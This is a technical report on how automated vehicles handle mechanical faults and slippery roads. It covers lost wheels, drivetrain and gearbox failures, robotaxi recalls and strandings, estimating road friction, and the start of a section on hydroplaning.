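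A car that loses a wheel can balance on the other three if its centre of mass lies inside the triangle they form, so the effect depends on which wheel is missing. The hatchback above carries 63% of its weight on the front axle, so it would drop onto the empty corner if it lost a front wheel but could balance without a rear one. The I-PACE carries about half its weight on each axle, so braking or the position of the passengers could determine whether it balances. Braking shifts weight forwards, which helps to hold up the car if a rear wheel is missing but presses the empty corner into the road if a front wheel is missing. The car also loses the missing wheel's braking force and sideways grip, and the metal that drags on the road in its place can neither roll nor steer.

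Researchers have paid little attention to lost wheels, which are not among the nine kinds of fault in Stolte's survey. No controller can steer or stop a wheel once it has come off. The wheel rolls away at roughly the car's speed and can hit someone far from the car. At 65 mph it would carry nearly nine times as much energy as the wheel in Los Angeles.

### Preventing bursts

Many bursts begin as slow leaks. Bareket and colleagues describe a 1973 crash on the New Jersey Turnpike in which a nail let air out of a truck's left steer tyre. The soft sidewall flexed more with each turn of the wheel and eventually failed. The truck crossed the guardrail and hit a car and a bus, and nine people died. The tyre industry told Bareket and colleagues that poor maintenance, mainly low pressure, was the primary cause of bursts, and that a well-kept tyre bursts only when it hits something. Manufacturers had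 an interest in blaming maintenance, but several crash investigations in the report support the claim. A pressure sensor that the software reads continuously can catch a slow leak long before the tyre fails.

The patent summarised by longform.social describes a truck that would estimate the chance of a tyre burst using temperature and cargo data as well as pressure. It would also take into account the weather along the route, the miles each tyre has run, and any potholes or debris that its sensors detect ahead. The truck could then reduce the risk before a tyre failed, for example by slowing down, since tyres heat up less at lower speeds, or by moving over to avoid a pothole. The patent is not evidence that any fleet uses the method or that its predictions are accurate.

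Engineers can also make a burst less harmful. In the 1975 tests, a roller fitted inside the tyre to support it when flat cut the average steering torque from 31 to 14 N·m and the peak drift from 0.67 to 0.43 m. An axle with its steering axis in line with the centre of the wheel cut the drift to 0.12 m, because the drag no longer had leverage to turn the wheels. Each result came from a single device on the trucks and tyres of the time. Run-flat tyres, which have sidewalls stiff enough to carry a car without air, are hard to scale up to heavy trucks. The manufacturer Goodyear calculated that a heavy truck's sidewalls would have to be 9 inches (23 cm) thick, according to Bareket and colleagues, and the tyre would be too heavy and run too hot.

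## Transmission and drive faults

Unlike a burst tyre, which pushes a vehicle off course, most faults between the motor and the wheels only stop it from speeding up. The steering and brakes still work, so the vehicle can roll to a halt under control. The main exception is a fault that locks the driven wheels, which can spin a car within about a second.

### From the motor to the wheels

Electric robotaxis have the simplest drivetrains. Each motor drives an axle through one fixed gear and turns about nine times for each turn of the wheels. A differential splits the torque between two half-shafts, one for each wheel, and lets the outer wheel turn faster in a bend. This design has fewer parts that can break, but it usually has no clutch, so the computer can't disconnect a motor that has seized.

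A car with a motor at each axle can keep driving if one fails. The few designs with a motor for each wheel can too, provided the steering or the other motors cancel the resulting yaw moment.

A diesel engine pulls well only over a narrow range of speeds, so a heavy truck needs many gears. Most new American long-haul trucks have an automated manual gearbox, often with 12 speeds, in which software operates the clutch and selects the gears. To change gear, the software cuts the engine's torque, opens the clutch, pulls the gearbox out of one gear, matches the engine's speed to the next, engages it and closes the clutch. *Fundamental limitations to no-jerk gearshifts of multi-speed transmission architectures in electric vehicles* (2020) explains that torque in a manual gearbox has to fall to zero during the change, while dual-clutch and automatic gearboxes can avoid this interruption. An automated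 manual therefore passes through neutral at every change, and a fault at that moment can leave it stuck there.

The effects of a fault depend more on what reaches the wheels than on which part broke.

| Fault | What the software sees | What the vehicle can still do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drive torque | The vehicle slows despite a command for power | Steer, brake and coast | Stopping in a live lane |
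| Reduced torque | Weaker acceleration than commanded | Drive slowly | Merging or crossing too slowly |
| Unwanted torque | Motor current or acceleration that nobody commanded | Steer, brake and cut the power | Wheelspin or a pull to one side |
| Locked driven wheels | Wheel speeds near zero while the other wheels roll | Steer with the remaining grip | A spin or a jackknife |
| Gearbox stuck in one gear | Shaft speeds that don't match the commanded gear | Drive within that gear's speed range | Stalling at low speed |
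| Gearbox stuck in neutral | The engine speeds up and the truck doesn't | Steer, brake and coast | No engine braking on a long descent |

### Unwanted torque and locked wheels

An electric motor that wrongly delivers 200 N·m through a nine-to-one gear pushes a 1,500 kg car forwards with about 5,600 N, enough to accelerate it at 3.7 m/s². On a dry road the brakes can overcome this. On ice the driven wheels would spin almost at once, leaving them with little sideways grip. If a single wheel motor pushes 2,000 N too hard, the yaw moment is about 1,600 N·m, the same as in the modelled front-tyre burst.

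The remedy in all these cases is to cut the current. The software can do this through the inverter, the electronics that feed the motor. If the inverter has failed, the software can open the contactors, the high-voltage switches between the battery and the rest of the car.

Locked wheels are harder to deal with. The rear tyres normally keep a car pointing forwards, because when the tail swings out they meet the road at an angle and push it back into line. If the rear wheels lock, their friction only opposes the direction of the slide, so when the tail has swung out by one degree the two tyres push it back with about 90 N instead of the usual 1,400 N. The front tyres still grip and turn the car further round.

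In a simple model of the 1,500 kg car at 65 mph with its front wheels held straight, a small swing of the tail doubles about every 0.15 s, so 1° becomes 16° in 0.6 s. If a fault monitor needed 0.3 s to confirm the lock, the swing would be four times as large before correction began. A locked front axle is less violent because the car stays stable, but it loses its steering and slides straight on in a bend.

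A seized motor or gear usually locks both wheels on an axle, because when the differential's input is stopped, one wheel can turn only if the other turns backwards. A seized bearing or brake locks one wheel, which also creates a yaw moment.

If a truck's drive wheels drag or lock, opening the clutch frees them when the cause is on the engine's side of the clutch. Suppose a truck cruising at 65 mph with its engine at 1,200 rpm shifts by mistake into a gear with twice the ratio. As the clutch closes, the wheels drag the engine up towards 2,400 rpm. On a wet road the drive tyres may slide instead, and the tractor can jackknife. Opening the clutch again lets the tyres roll. But the clutch is ahead of the gearbox, so opening it can't help if the gearbox has jammed with two gears engaged or the differential has seized.

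Similarly, cutting the current in an electric car removes the torque that the electronics produce, but it can't free a broken gear. It also doesn't fully release a permanent-magnet motor with short-circuited windings, because the turning magnets keep inducing a current that brakes the wheels.

The software can find the cause by elimination. It first releases the brake on the locked wheel, then cuts the drive or opens the clutch. If the wheel still doesn't turn, the fault is mechanical, and the software can only steer against the car's swing until it stops. With the rear axle locked on a dry road and no other braking, stopping from 65 mph takes nearly ten seconds and 140 m. Few researchers have tested this. Stolte found six publications on locked or spinning wheels and just one on failures of the anti-lock and anti-spin systems that normally prevent them.

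### Failed gear changes

Stuck gears are among the easier faults to diagnose. If the gearbox has engaged a gear with ratio i, its input shaft should turn i times as fast as its output shaft, so the residual is

r = ω_in − i·ω_out

Suppose the output shaft turns at 1,200 rpm and the software has commanded a change from 11th gear, with a ratio of 1.28, to 12th, with a ratio of 1. If the change has worked, the input shaft also turns at 1,200 rpm. If the gearbox has stayed in 11th, the input shaft turns at 1,536 rpm and the residual is 336 rpm. In neutral, the speeds of the two shafts have no fixed relation. If the shaft speeds match the commanded ratio but the engine turns faster than the input shaft, the clutch is slipping. These differences are much larger than the 0.3% change in wheel speed that indicates a soft tyre.

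Once the software has identified the current gear, it can often work around the fault. It can retry the change, or skip the failed gear and use the one above or below it. A truck stuck in top gear can keep cruising, but if its engine turns at 1,200 rpm at 65 mph and idles at 600, it can't go below about 32 mph without opening or slipping the clutch. Once stopped, it may be unable to pull away, so it should stop somewhere it won't need to drive away from.

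A vehicle whose clutch won't open can also sometimes keep driving. *Semi-automated transmission control for motorcycle gearshift* (2024) describes a "Quick-Shift" method that changes gear by controlling the engine's torque alone, though this causes considerable mechanical stress. Some truck drivers do much the same with manual gearboxes, matching engine speed by ear without using the clutch. An automated truck could in principle use this method as a fallback while moving, but it would stall when it stopped unless it shifted into neutral first.

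Neutral is dangerous mainly on long descents. A 36-tonne truck holding 25 m/s (56 mph) down a 6% grade has to shed about 420 kW beyond what air drag and rolling resistance absorb. The engine brake normally takes much of this, but in neutral the wheel brakes have to take all of it. Every 36 seconds, they absorb as much heat as in a full stop from 65 mph. The software would have to slow the truck early, while the brakes were still cool, instead of holding its speed.

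Very little published work covers transmission faults under automated driving. No public study appears to measure how quickly a driverless truck detects a failed gear change, how often its fallback gear works, or how it behaves when the gearbox locks. Research on gearboxes tends to take place away from the road. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study at Ford, uses data from tests at the end of the production line. Such tests can catch a faulty gearbox before it goes into a truck, but they don't measure how the truck responds if a gearbox that passed later fails at 65 mph. Much of the research on vehicle control doesn't cover this either, because it assumes a separate motor for each wheel and no gears to change.

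### Limp mode

When a part overheats or a sensor reading makes no sense, the motor or gearbox controller often limits power to prevent further damage. Drivers call this limp mode. An automated vehicle can keep driving in limp mode, but its planner has to take the limit into account.

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to turn across traffic and has to cover 15 m to clear the junction. At 3 m/s² this takes 3.2 s. If limp mode allows only 1 m/s², it takes 5.5 s, and a gap that looked safe is too short. The software can avoid misjudging the gap by passing the new limit to the planner as soon as the controller imposes it, or by testing the acceleration on a clear stretch of road first.

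Gradients matter more on a highway. The 36-tonne truck with 300 kW at its wheels can climb a 3% grade at about 47 mph. With half the power it manages about 25 mph, which is slow enough for drivers behind to misjudge its speed. The problem doesn't show on flat roads, where the truck needs only about 150 kW to hold 65 mph.

### How far a vehicle can coast

A car that has lost all drive slows through air drag and friction alone. At a steady 0.3 m/s², which is within the range of the coast-down tests on cars with sound tyres, a car travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) rolls

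d = v² / (2a) = 29² / 0.6 ≈ 1,400 m

before it stops, and takes about 97 seconds. Real drag falls with speed, so this is an approximation.

Not all of that distance is useful, because after 1 km the car has slowed to about 35 mph in traffic that may be moving at 65 mph. If exits are 3 km apart and the fault happens at a random point, the car has about a one in two chance of having an exit within its 1.4 km, and about a one in three chance of reaching one at 35 mph or more. With exits 10 km apart, these chances drop to about 14% and 10%.

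The gradient changes the answer greatly, because each 1% of slope adds or removes about 0.1 m/s².

| Road | Deceleration | Distance from 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 4% uphill | 0.69 m/s² | 0.6 km |
| 2% uphill | 0.50 m/s² | 0.8 km |
| Flat | 0.30 m/s² | 1.4 km |
| 2% downhill | 0.10 m/s² | 4 km |

Traffic can also take away much of the distance a car can coast. A car that has to brake to 20 m/s behind slower vehicles can't regain the speed and has only about 670 m left to roll. A heavy truck rolls further because its weight is large compared with its air drag. With typical values for tyres and drag, a 36-tonne truck in neutral would roll more than 4 km on a flat road.

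Late detection also means the car travels farther before it responds. A car that loses drive at 65 mph covers about 140 m in the next five seconds, which is enough to miss an exit ramp. Motor current shows the loss almost immediately when the car is commanding torque. On a gentle descent it may be commanding none, and the fault can then stay hidden until the road levels out. A brief, small torque command every few seconds would reveal it sooner.

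A robotaxi that loses drive at 30 mph rolls only about 300 m, and one that loses drive while waiting at a junction can't move at all. The vehicle therefore has to start looking for a place to stop as soon as it detects the fault, while it is still moving.

### Recalls for lost drive

Crash data leave out vehicles that lose drive and stop safely, so recall filings give a better idea of how drive fails. Most of these filings, however, concern cars with human drivers.

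Hyundai's recall is the clearest case of a robotaxi model with a known drive fault. In June 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation after owners of 2022 Ioniq 5s reported losing power, in some cases immediately after a warning lamp came on. The cause was the charging unit for the car's 12-volt battery. When it fails, that battery drains and the car can eventually lose all drive, even with plenty of charge in the main battery. A recall followed. In November 2024 Hyundai reported another, for 145,642 vehicles, according to *Loss of drive power from damaged charging unit* (2024). An NHTSA recall document lists the 2024 Ioniq 5 Robotaxi among the affected models.

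When the cars detect the fault, they enter a "fail-safe" mode that allows full power at first, then gradually reduces it as the 12-volt battery drains. According to AutoInformed, this lasts about 20 to 40 minutes, with warning lights, chimes and a noticeable loss of power. At 30 mph, a car would cover 10 miles in 20 minutes, enough to reach a depot in many cities. A driverless version would have less time if its computers drew on the same battery, and its software would have to respond to the warnings because there may be nobody in the car who can.

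Tesla's contactor fault gives no such warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V690* (2025) covers 12,963 cars, including 7,925 Model Ys from the 2026 model year, whose contactors may have a poor connection that can make them open while the car is moving. The message telling drivers to pull over appears only after the car loses power. Tesla estimated that 1% of the cars had the defect. By October 7, 2025, it knew of 36 warranty claims and 26 field reports, but no crashes. Tesla's robotaxi service started with Model Ys, but the filing doesn't mention robotaxis, so it's unclear whether any were recalled.

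A second motor doesn't help with this fault, because both motors draw power through the same contactors, but it does help with faults further along the drivetrain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V193* (2026) concerns Lucid Air cars with loose bolts that can let a half-shaft come away from the drive unit. If one half-shaft comes away, an ordinary differential sends no useful torque to the other wheel, so a car with one drive unit can lose all its drive. Lucid left models with more than one drive unit out of the recall because they weren't at risk.

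Another fault was an inverter that could fail in 2,039 rear-wheel-drive Lucid cars. As part of its fix, Lucid planned a software update that continually checks for the failure, according to *Inverter may fail and cause a loss of drive power* (2026). NHTSA's *Park Outside* (2026) covers a recall of the Jaguar I-PACE, which Waymo uses, but that recall concerns overheating batteries in 2020 and 2021 models.

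### The San Francisco strandings of 4 July 2026

In the best-known case of robotaxis losing drive, the cars ran out of charge rather than suffering a broken part. After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED (2026) reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked parking for hours. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reported that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. Waymo said that the batteries had died in the traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

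A stationary robotaxi still uses power for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. The last 10% of a 90 kWh battery, roughly the size of the I-PACE's, would last 4.5 hours at 2 kW and three hours at 3 kW. Cars that ran out of charge during an evening's jam had therefore probably entered it with little charge or already spent hours waiting nearby. Waymo told ABC7 that "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted "several" of its vehicles, which leaves open how much charge they had at the start.

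The cars were stuck before their batteries ran out, so dead batteries don't explain why they couldn't get out. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service that night. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get remote help. He also said that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. His explanation fits the events, though Waymo hasn't confirmed it.

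A battery drains over hours, so the software has more time to respond than when a half-shaft breaks. It could send a car to a charger before the car enters a crowded area, or keep a larger reserve on the night of a big event. It could also park the car legally while there is still enough energy to move. The operator has to plan this for the whole fleet, because the same traffic jam drains many cars at once and tow trucks have to get through it to reach them.

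San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars had become "immobilized in travel lanes" and had brought traffic to a standstill, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Lurie wanted companies to prove, before deploying their cars, that they could keep people moving and respond to breakdowns in real time. A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would make companies responsible for hotlines and for training first responders, who are often the first to reach a disabled car.

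## Estimating how slippery the road is

Almost every response to a fault depends on the friction coefficient μ, but no sensor on an ordinary vehicle reads it directly, so software has to estimate it in one of two ways. Effect-based methods infer grip from how the vehicle responds to steering, braking and motor torque. They measure grip itself, but work well only when the tyres are already close to their limit. Cause-based methods examine the road surface ahead, which gives earlier warning, but they rely on indirect clues to grip, such as how shiny the asphalt looks.

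### Why gentle driving reveals so little

As a driver brakes harder, slip and braking force rise together along a curve. The curve is almost straight at first, and its slope depends mainly on the tyre's stiffness. The road starts to matter when parts of the contact patch begin to slide and the curve flattens towards its peak. Each type of road has its own peak force and best slip value (*A Data-Driven Slip Estimation Approach for Effective Braking Control*, 2022).

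The brush model, a standard simplification, treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles. It gives the slip as

s = (3μ/k) × [1 − (1 − f/μ)^(1/3)]

where f is the braking force divided by the load on the tyre and k is the tyre's stiffness. With k = 20, a typical value for a car tyre, the slip at different rates of braking is as follows.

| Braking | Dry road (μ = 0.8) | Wet road (μ = 0.5) | Snow (μ = 0.3) |
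|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 0.52% | 0.54% | 0.57% |
| 0.2 g | 1.10% | 1.17% | 1.38% |
| 0.3 g | 1.74% | 1.97% | 4.5% (the limit) |
| 0.45 g | 2.89% | 4.02% | Impossible |

Most everyday braking is at 0.1 to 0.2 g. At 0.1 g and 65 mph, slip on the wet and dry roads differs by 0.015 percentage points, or about 4 mm/s of wheel speed. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) simulated typical car sensors with random errors of 100 mm/s in satellite-measured speed and about 16 mm/s in wheel speed. Averaging many readings reduces random errors but not constant ones. If a tyre's radius is 1 mm smaller than the software assumes, the error in wheel speed is twenty times the difference between wet and dry.

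Gentle driving gives a lower limit on grip. If a car brakes at 0.3 g without sliding, the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.3 at that spot, but the road 50 m further on may be different.

### Estimating grip from the vehicle's motion

The slip-slope method estimates the surface from the steepness of the straight part of the curve, on the theory that the line is slightly steeper on roads with more grip. It needs few sensors, but *Segmented Estimation of Road Adhesion Coefficient Based on Multimodal Vehicle Dynamics Fusion* notes problems with its robustness and calibration. The steepness also changes with the tyre's temperature, wear and pressure, and Ojala warns that it may not track friction across different surfaces.

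Waiting for the curve of force against slip to bend is more reliable. In the brush model, a tyre using 30% of its available grip slips 12% more than the initial straight line predicts, and one using 50% slips 24% more. If temperature and wear leave the tyre's stiffness uncertain by 20%, the bend is detectable only when the tyre is using nearly half of its grip. On dry asphalt that means braking at about 0.35 g, which is harder than drivers normally brake in traffic.

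Steering gives an earlier sign of how much grip is left. In a bend, the tyres' sideways force produces a torque that tries to straighten the front wheels. At first, both the force and the torque rise in proportion to the slip angle, which is the angle between where the tyre points and where it travels. In the brush model, a tyre using 30% of its grip produces 30% less torque than a proportional rise would give, but only 11% less sideways force. On a real car, the caster angle adds a torque that doesn't fall off in the same way, which weakens the signal. The method doesn't work on a straight road.

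Many estimators combine all these signals in a Kalman filter, which blends a model's predictions with measurements according to how uncertain each is. Ojala tested eight versions on a simulated route with patches of different friction. The four basic versions had an average error of 0.26 to 0.29, about the difference between a dry road and a wet one. Their uncertainty ranges were also too narrow. In the two worst cases, the range that should have contained the true value 68% of the time did so only 8 to 9% of the time. The other four versions ignored moments when the slip was too small to measure, which cut the average error to between 0.10 and 0.14.

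Ojala's own method reached an error of 0.05 by processing the data after the drive and using only moments when slip exceeded 15%, by which point the tyres had reached their limit. The results come too late to help the car that recorded the data, but a fleet could share them as a map with cars that follow. The simulated car deliberately braked, accelerated and steered hard on perfectly level ground, and Ojala expects larger errors in normal driving.

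Machine learning may find patterns during steady cruising that the formulas miss. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, from the tyre manufacturer Goodyear, used about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice, mostly on public roads. One model correctly classified 92% of the snow and ice samples and 98% of the dry and damp ones, from four seconds of wheel speed and acceleration data each.

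Those figures probably overstate the model's performance, because overlapping samples from the same drive could appear in both the training and test data. All the data came from one type of electric car on winter tyres. The researchers left out wet roads because they could not measure the water's depth, and because tyres behave much the same on wet and dry roads at low slip.

If a car spends only 1% of its time on snow, even a 2% error rate on dry roads would make about two-thirds of its slippery-road warnings false. Smoothing the output over 30 results removes some of these, but it delays detection by around three seconds, and a car at 65 mph travels about 87 m in that time.

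### Sensing the road ahead

Cause-based methods can use any of several sensors and data sources.

| Source | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared sensor | Reflection at wavelengths that water, ice and snow absorb differently | Expensive |
| Camera | Colour, gloss, texture and reflections | Darkness, fog and surfaces that look alike |
| Lidar | Strength and number of returning laser pulses | Few pulses return from a wet road |
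| Microphone | Tyre noise | Covers only the road already under the tyres |
| Weather stations and forecasts | Temperature, humidity and rain | Conditions can differ a short distance away |
| Other vehicles | Slip or grip at places they have passed | Old reports and different tyres |

Near-infrared sensors are the most direct way to tell water from ice. *Current Non-Contact Road Surface Condition Detection Schemes and Technical Challenges* describes a Swedish system that compares reflections at 980, 1,310 and 1,550 nanometres.

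Weaker lidar echoes can indicate a wet road. The wet surface reflects laser pulses away like a mirror, which weakens the echoes by an amount that depends on the depth of the water, according to *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022). *Classification Method of Road Surface Condition and Type with LiDAR* (2023) uses the strength and number of these echoes to classify four areas of road in front of the car in about 10 ms.

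In *Detecting Road Surface Wetness from Audio*, Abdić, Fridman and colleagues (2015) used a microphone behind a car's rear tyre to tell wet roads from dry ones. They drove three routes around Boston, once wet and once dry. Their neural network reached an average recall of 93.2% on routes it had not trained on, and on one route it made all its errors below 2.9 mph. They left estimating the water's depth to future work. Later acoustic classifiers reached up to 98%, according to *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026).

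Cameras are the cheapest option because automated vehicles already carry them. In *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024) trained a network on winter images from Finnish roadside cameras, using readings from nearby optical sensors as the correct answers. The full set had 48,791 images from 58 cameras. At sites new to the network, its average error was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, an error they called "quite notable". On the optical sensor's original scale, from 0.09 to 0.82, that is about 0.11.

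Ojala and Seppänen (2023), in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation*, used a windscreen camera instead, and their network also gave an uncertainty range for each estimate. That range matters as much to a planner as the estimate. However, they had only 4,330 samples from 12 days of driving.

Ice is particularly hard to see. Yang, Xu and Yang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding*, showed short clips from roadside cameras to an AI model that interprets video and text. With detailed instructions, the model correctly labelled 57 to 59% of the clips in each of three classes of rainy road, but only three of the 21 clips in the ice-warning class. When also given weather data such as temperature and humidity, it labelled all 21 correctly.

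This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' description of the icy class mentioned low temperature and high humidity. With a simpler instruction the pattern reversed, and the model classified 16 icy clips correctly from video alone but only three with the weather data. Weather data probably help, since black ice is nearly invisible, but 21 clips are too few to show how much.

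### How researchers score puddle detectors

A puddle detector labels each pixel in an image as standing water or not. The simplest score is the share of pixels it labels correctly, but this is misleading because puddles usually fill a small part of the image. If water covers 2% of the pixels, a detector that never labels any pixel as water still scores 98%.

Researchers therefore mostly use intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the detector and a human marked as water, divided by the number that either marked. If a puddle covers 1,000 pixels and the detector marks 1,000, of which 800 are correct, the intersection is 800, the union is 1,200 and the score is 67%.

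The score also depends on how accurately people labelled the images. In *AGSENet*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found significant mislabelling in a widely used set of puddle images and corrected it before testing their detector. They also built sets of night and foggy images. Puddles are hard to detect mainly because they reflect the colours of the sky, trees and cars around them. The detector uses these reflections as a clue, and it beat earlier ones by 2 points on the corrected images, 1 point at night and 0.6 points in fog.

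Such detectors are fast enough for a car. *ABCDWaveNet* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) processed 25 images a second on the kind of small computer used in vehicles. At 65 mph the car moves about 1.2 m between images, so processing speed is a much smaller problem than accuracy.

### Why "wet" is not a friction value

Image datasets usually sort roads into a few classes. *RoadFormer* (2025) uses dry, wet, water, snow and ice. A planner could assign a friction value to each class, but grip varies widely within a class. A film of water on rough asphalt may reduce grip only slightly for a new tyre at 30 mph but greatly for a bald tyre at 65 mph.

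*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that grip depends on the tyre as well as the road, and can differ even between tyres on the same vehicle. For this reason, Ojala and Seppänen caution that an optical road sensor's reading is not the friction coefficient. Software would have to convert the reading using data on the vehicle's tyres, including their wear.

Water depth is even harder to judge from an image, because a camera mostly records light reflected from the water's surface. *Methodology for Real-Time Hydroplaning Risk Estimation Using an Intelligent Tire System* (Vilsan, Sandu and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements from 587 German weather stations in which nearly 99% of water depths were below 1 mm. A detector trained on ordinary rainy days may therefore have had few examples of the depths that matter most for hydroplaning.

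*Estimation of Water Depth on Road Surfaces Using Accelerometric Signals* describes existing depth sensors as too large and expensive for fleets of cars, and instead measures how spray shakes the wheel arch. Earlier tests found that this vibration corresponded closely to the water's depth, but only for films thinner than 0.25 mm. A vehicle with a precise map of the dry road could in principle calculate a puddle's depth from its outline, because the surface of still water is level.

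### Tyres with built-in sensors

Sensors inside the tyre are closest to the contact patch. Danci, Burnete and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Tires for Electric and Autonomous Vehicles*, review designs that use accelerometers, strain sensors or films that produce a voltage when they bend. They call a tyre "predictive" only if it measures its contact with the road, estimates something it can't sense directly, such as μ, uses that estimate to predict a loss of grip, and passes the result to the vehicle's controls. Many products sold as smart tyres only measure their contact with the road.

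Vilsan and colleagues put a thin force sensor in a tread groove to measure how hard the water pushed up on it. At 65 mph, the sensor took about eight readings each time it passed through the contact patch. They used the readings to estimate how much of the tyre's drainage capacity was in use. On a Virginia highway in light to moderate rain, the average was 12.6% at 45 mph and 21.3% at 65 mph.

Researchers inferred from a Maryland weather station's rainfall records that the water on the highway was 0.2 to 0.3 mm deep, then checked the method on a test track with 1 mm of water. A tyre sensor could show the safety margin shrinking as rain gets heavier, but it can't detect a puddle before the tyre reaches it.

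### Planning with an uncertain estimate

Overestimating friction is much more dangerous than underestimating it, so a planner should use a value that the actual friction will probably exceed. Suppose a camera estimates μ at 0.50 with an average error of 0.11, as in the Finnish roadside study. For simplicity, this treats the study's scale as the friction coefficient. A planner that subtracts twice the average error would use 0.28. If the errors followed a bell curve, the actual friction would still be below 0.28 about 6% of the time.

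The lower value changes the whole plan. The table assumes that the vehicle takes 0.5 s to react.

| Part of the plan | μ = 0.50 | μ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed that allows a stop within 80 m | 57 mph | 44 mph |
| Gap at 45 mph behind a car whose tyres grip a third better | 20 m | 28 m |
| Speed in a bend of 100 m radius, using half the grip | 35 mph | 26 mph |
| Duration of a lane change, using a quarter of the grip | 4.4 s | 5.8 s |

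If μ is really 0.50, the cautious plan adds about two minutes to a 10 km drive. If μ is really 0.28 and an obstacle appears 80 m ahead of a car driving at 57 mph, the car will hit it at about 38 mph. But caution can also cause crashes, because a car going much slower than surrounding traffic is more likely to be hit from behind. A fleet that reacts to every false warning would also be slow or out of service on many ordinary days.

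Automatic emergency braking usually assumes dry-road grip to avoid braking unnecessarily, according to the Goodyear study, but this means it can brake too late on slippery roads. At 30 mph on packed snow, a system that waited until the last moment when it could still stop in time on a dry road would brake about 20 m too late.

A planner can avoid some unnecessary caution by updating its friction estimate during the drive. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) describes a planner that lowers its assumed grip when the vehicle's motion differs from what its model predicts. It lowers the value gradually because a sudden drop could leave it with no path that satisfies its new limits. In simulations with friction coefficients (μ) between 0.2 and 1.05, it finished 24.4% faster than a planner that was always conservative.

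Bergerhoff, Baader and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing*, tested a related idea on a real student racing car. Their software raises or lowers a grip factor for each part of the track according to how stable the car was there, without estimating μ. Lap times improved by 35% over ten laps. A robotaxi can't explore its limits on public roads as a racing car can on an empty circuit, but a fleet that drives the same streets all day could pool what its cars measure in normal driving.

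The planner can also choose a part of the road with more traction. On snow, the tracks left by other vehicles usually offer more than the untouched surface. In *Tracking the Invisible*, Yang and Bos (2026) combined colour and thermal cameras to find these tracks. They trained their network on the path the car went on to drive, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

### Robotaxis in rain, snow and ice

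Early automated vehicles mostly avoided the problem. The University of Michigan's Mcity shuttle stopped running when rain or snow was heavy enough to need continuous wiping, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021). General Motors prohibited drivers from using its Super Cruise driver-assistance system on slippery roads.

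According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and the company was extending its testing to snowier winters. A cold road can be dry, so driving in freezing temperatures is not the same as driving on ice. Heavy rain can still stop the service. Waymo paused it in San Francisco in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

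The company's expansion plans now depend on snow. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities*, reported in July that Denver would be one of them. Waymo is also heading for Toronto, where experts expect it to need more training data and time to adjust to snow, according to Hughes (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*

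WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reported that Waymo and Tesla are both bringing robotaxis to Detroit, which may make it the most useful place to compare them. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's cars could treat weak lidar echoes as a sign of water, which Tesla's cars can't do. Both companies' cars can compare wheel speed with motor torque. Neither company appears to have published how accurately its cars estimate grip, or how slippery a road has to be before they stop carrying passengers.

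## Hydroplaning and flooded roads

A film of water a few millimetres deep can lift a car's tyres off the road at highway speed, which is called hydroplaning or aquaplaning. Even at walking pace, half a metre of water can strand a car or float it away. Slowing down prevents hydroplaning but doesn't make a flooded road passable. Waymo's flood recall followed an incident in which a car slowed down and then drove into floodwater.

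### How water lifts a tyre

A rolling tyre has to push water aside before its rubber can touch the road. At 65 mph, a tread 0.2 m wide in 3 mm of water has to move about 17 litres every second, and the water under the contact patch has roughly four thousandths of a second to escape. Because water has mass, it resists being moved that quickly, and pressure builds up under the front edge of the tyre.

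At moderate speeds, this pressure lifts only the front of the contact patch, and the rubber further back still touches the road. Engineers call this partial hydroplaning. The water carries part of the load, so the rubber presses on the road with less force and has less grip. As speed rises, the wedge of water reaches further back. Full hydroplaning begins when the water carries the entire load, according to *Tires and Hydroplaning* (1968).

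*Review of Causes and Alleviation of Low Tire Traction on Wet Runways*, a NASA review by Horne, Yager and Taylor, calls this process dynamic hydroplaning and lists two other causes of lost traction. In viscous hydroplaning, a very thin film of water stays between the rubber and a smooth surface, which can happen at much lower speeds. The third cause is heat damage to the tread rubber during a long skid on a locked wheel, which anti-lock brakes should largely prevent on a car.

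### NASA's 1963 rule

The usual estimate of the speed for full hydroplaning goes back to Horne and Dreher's *Phenomena of pneumatic tire hydroplaning*, which NASA published in 1963:

v = 10.35√p

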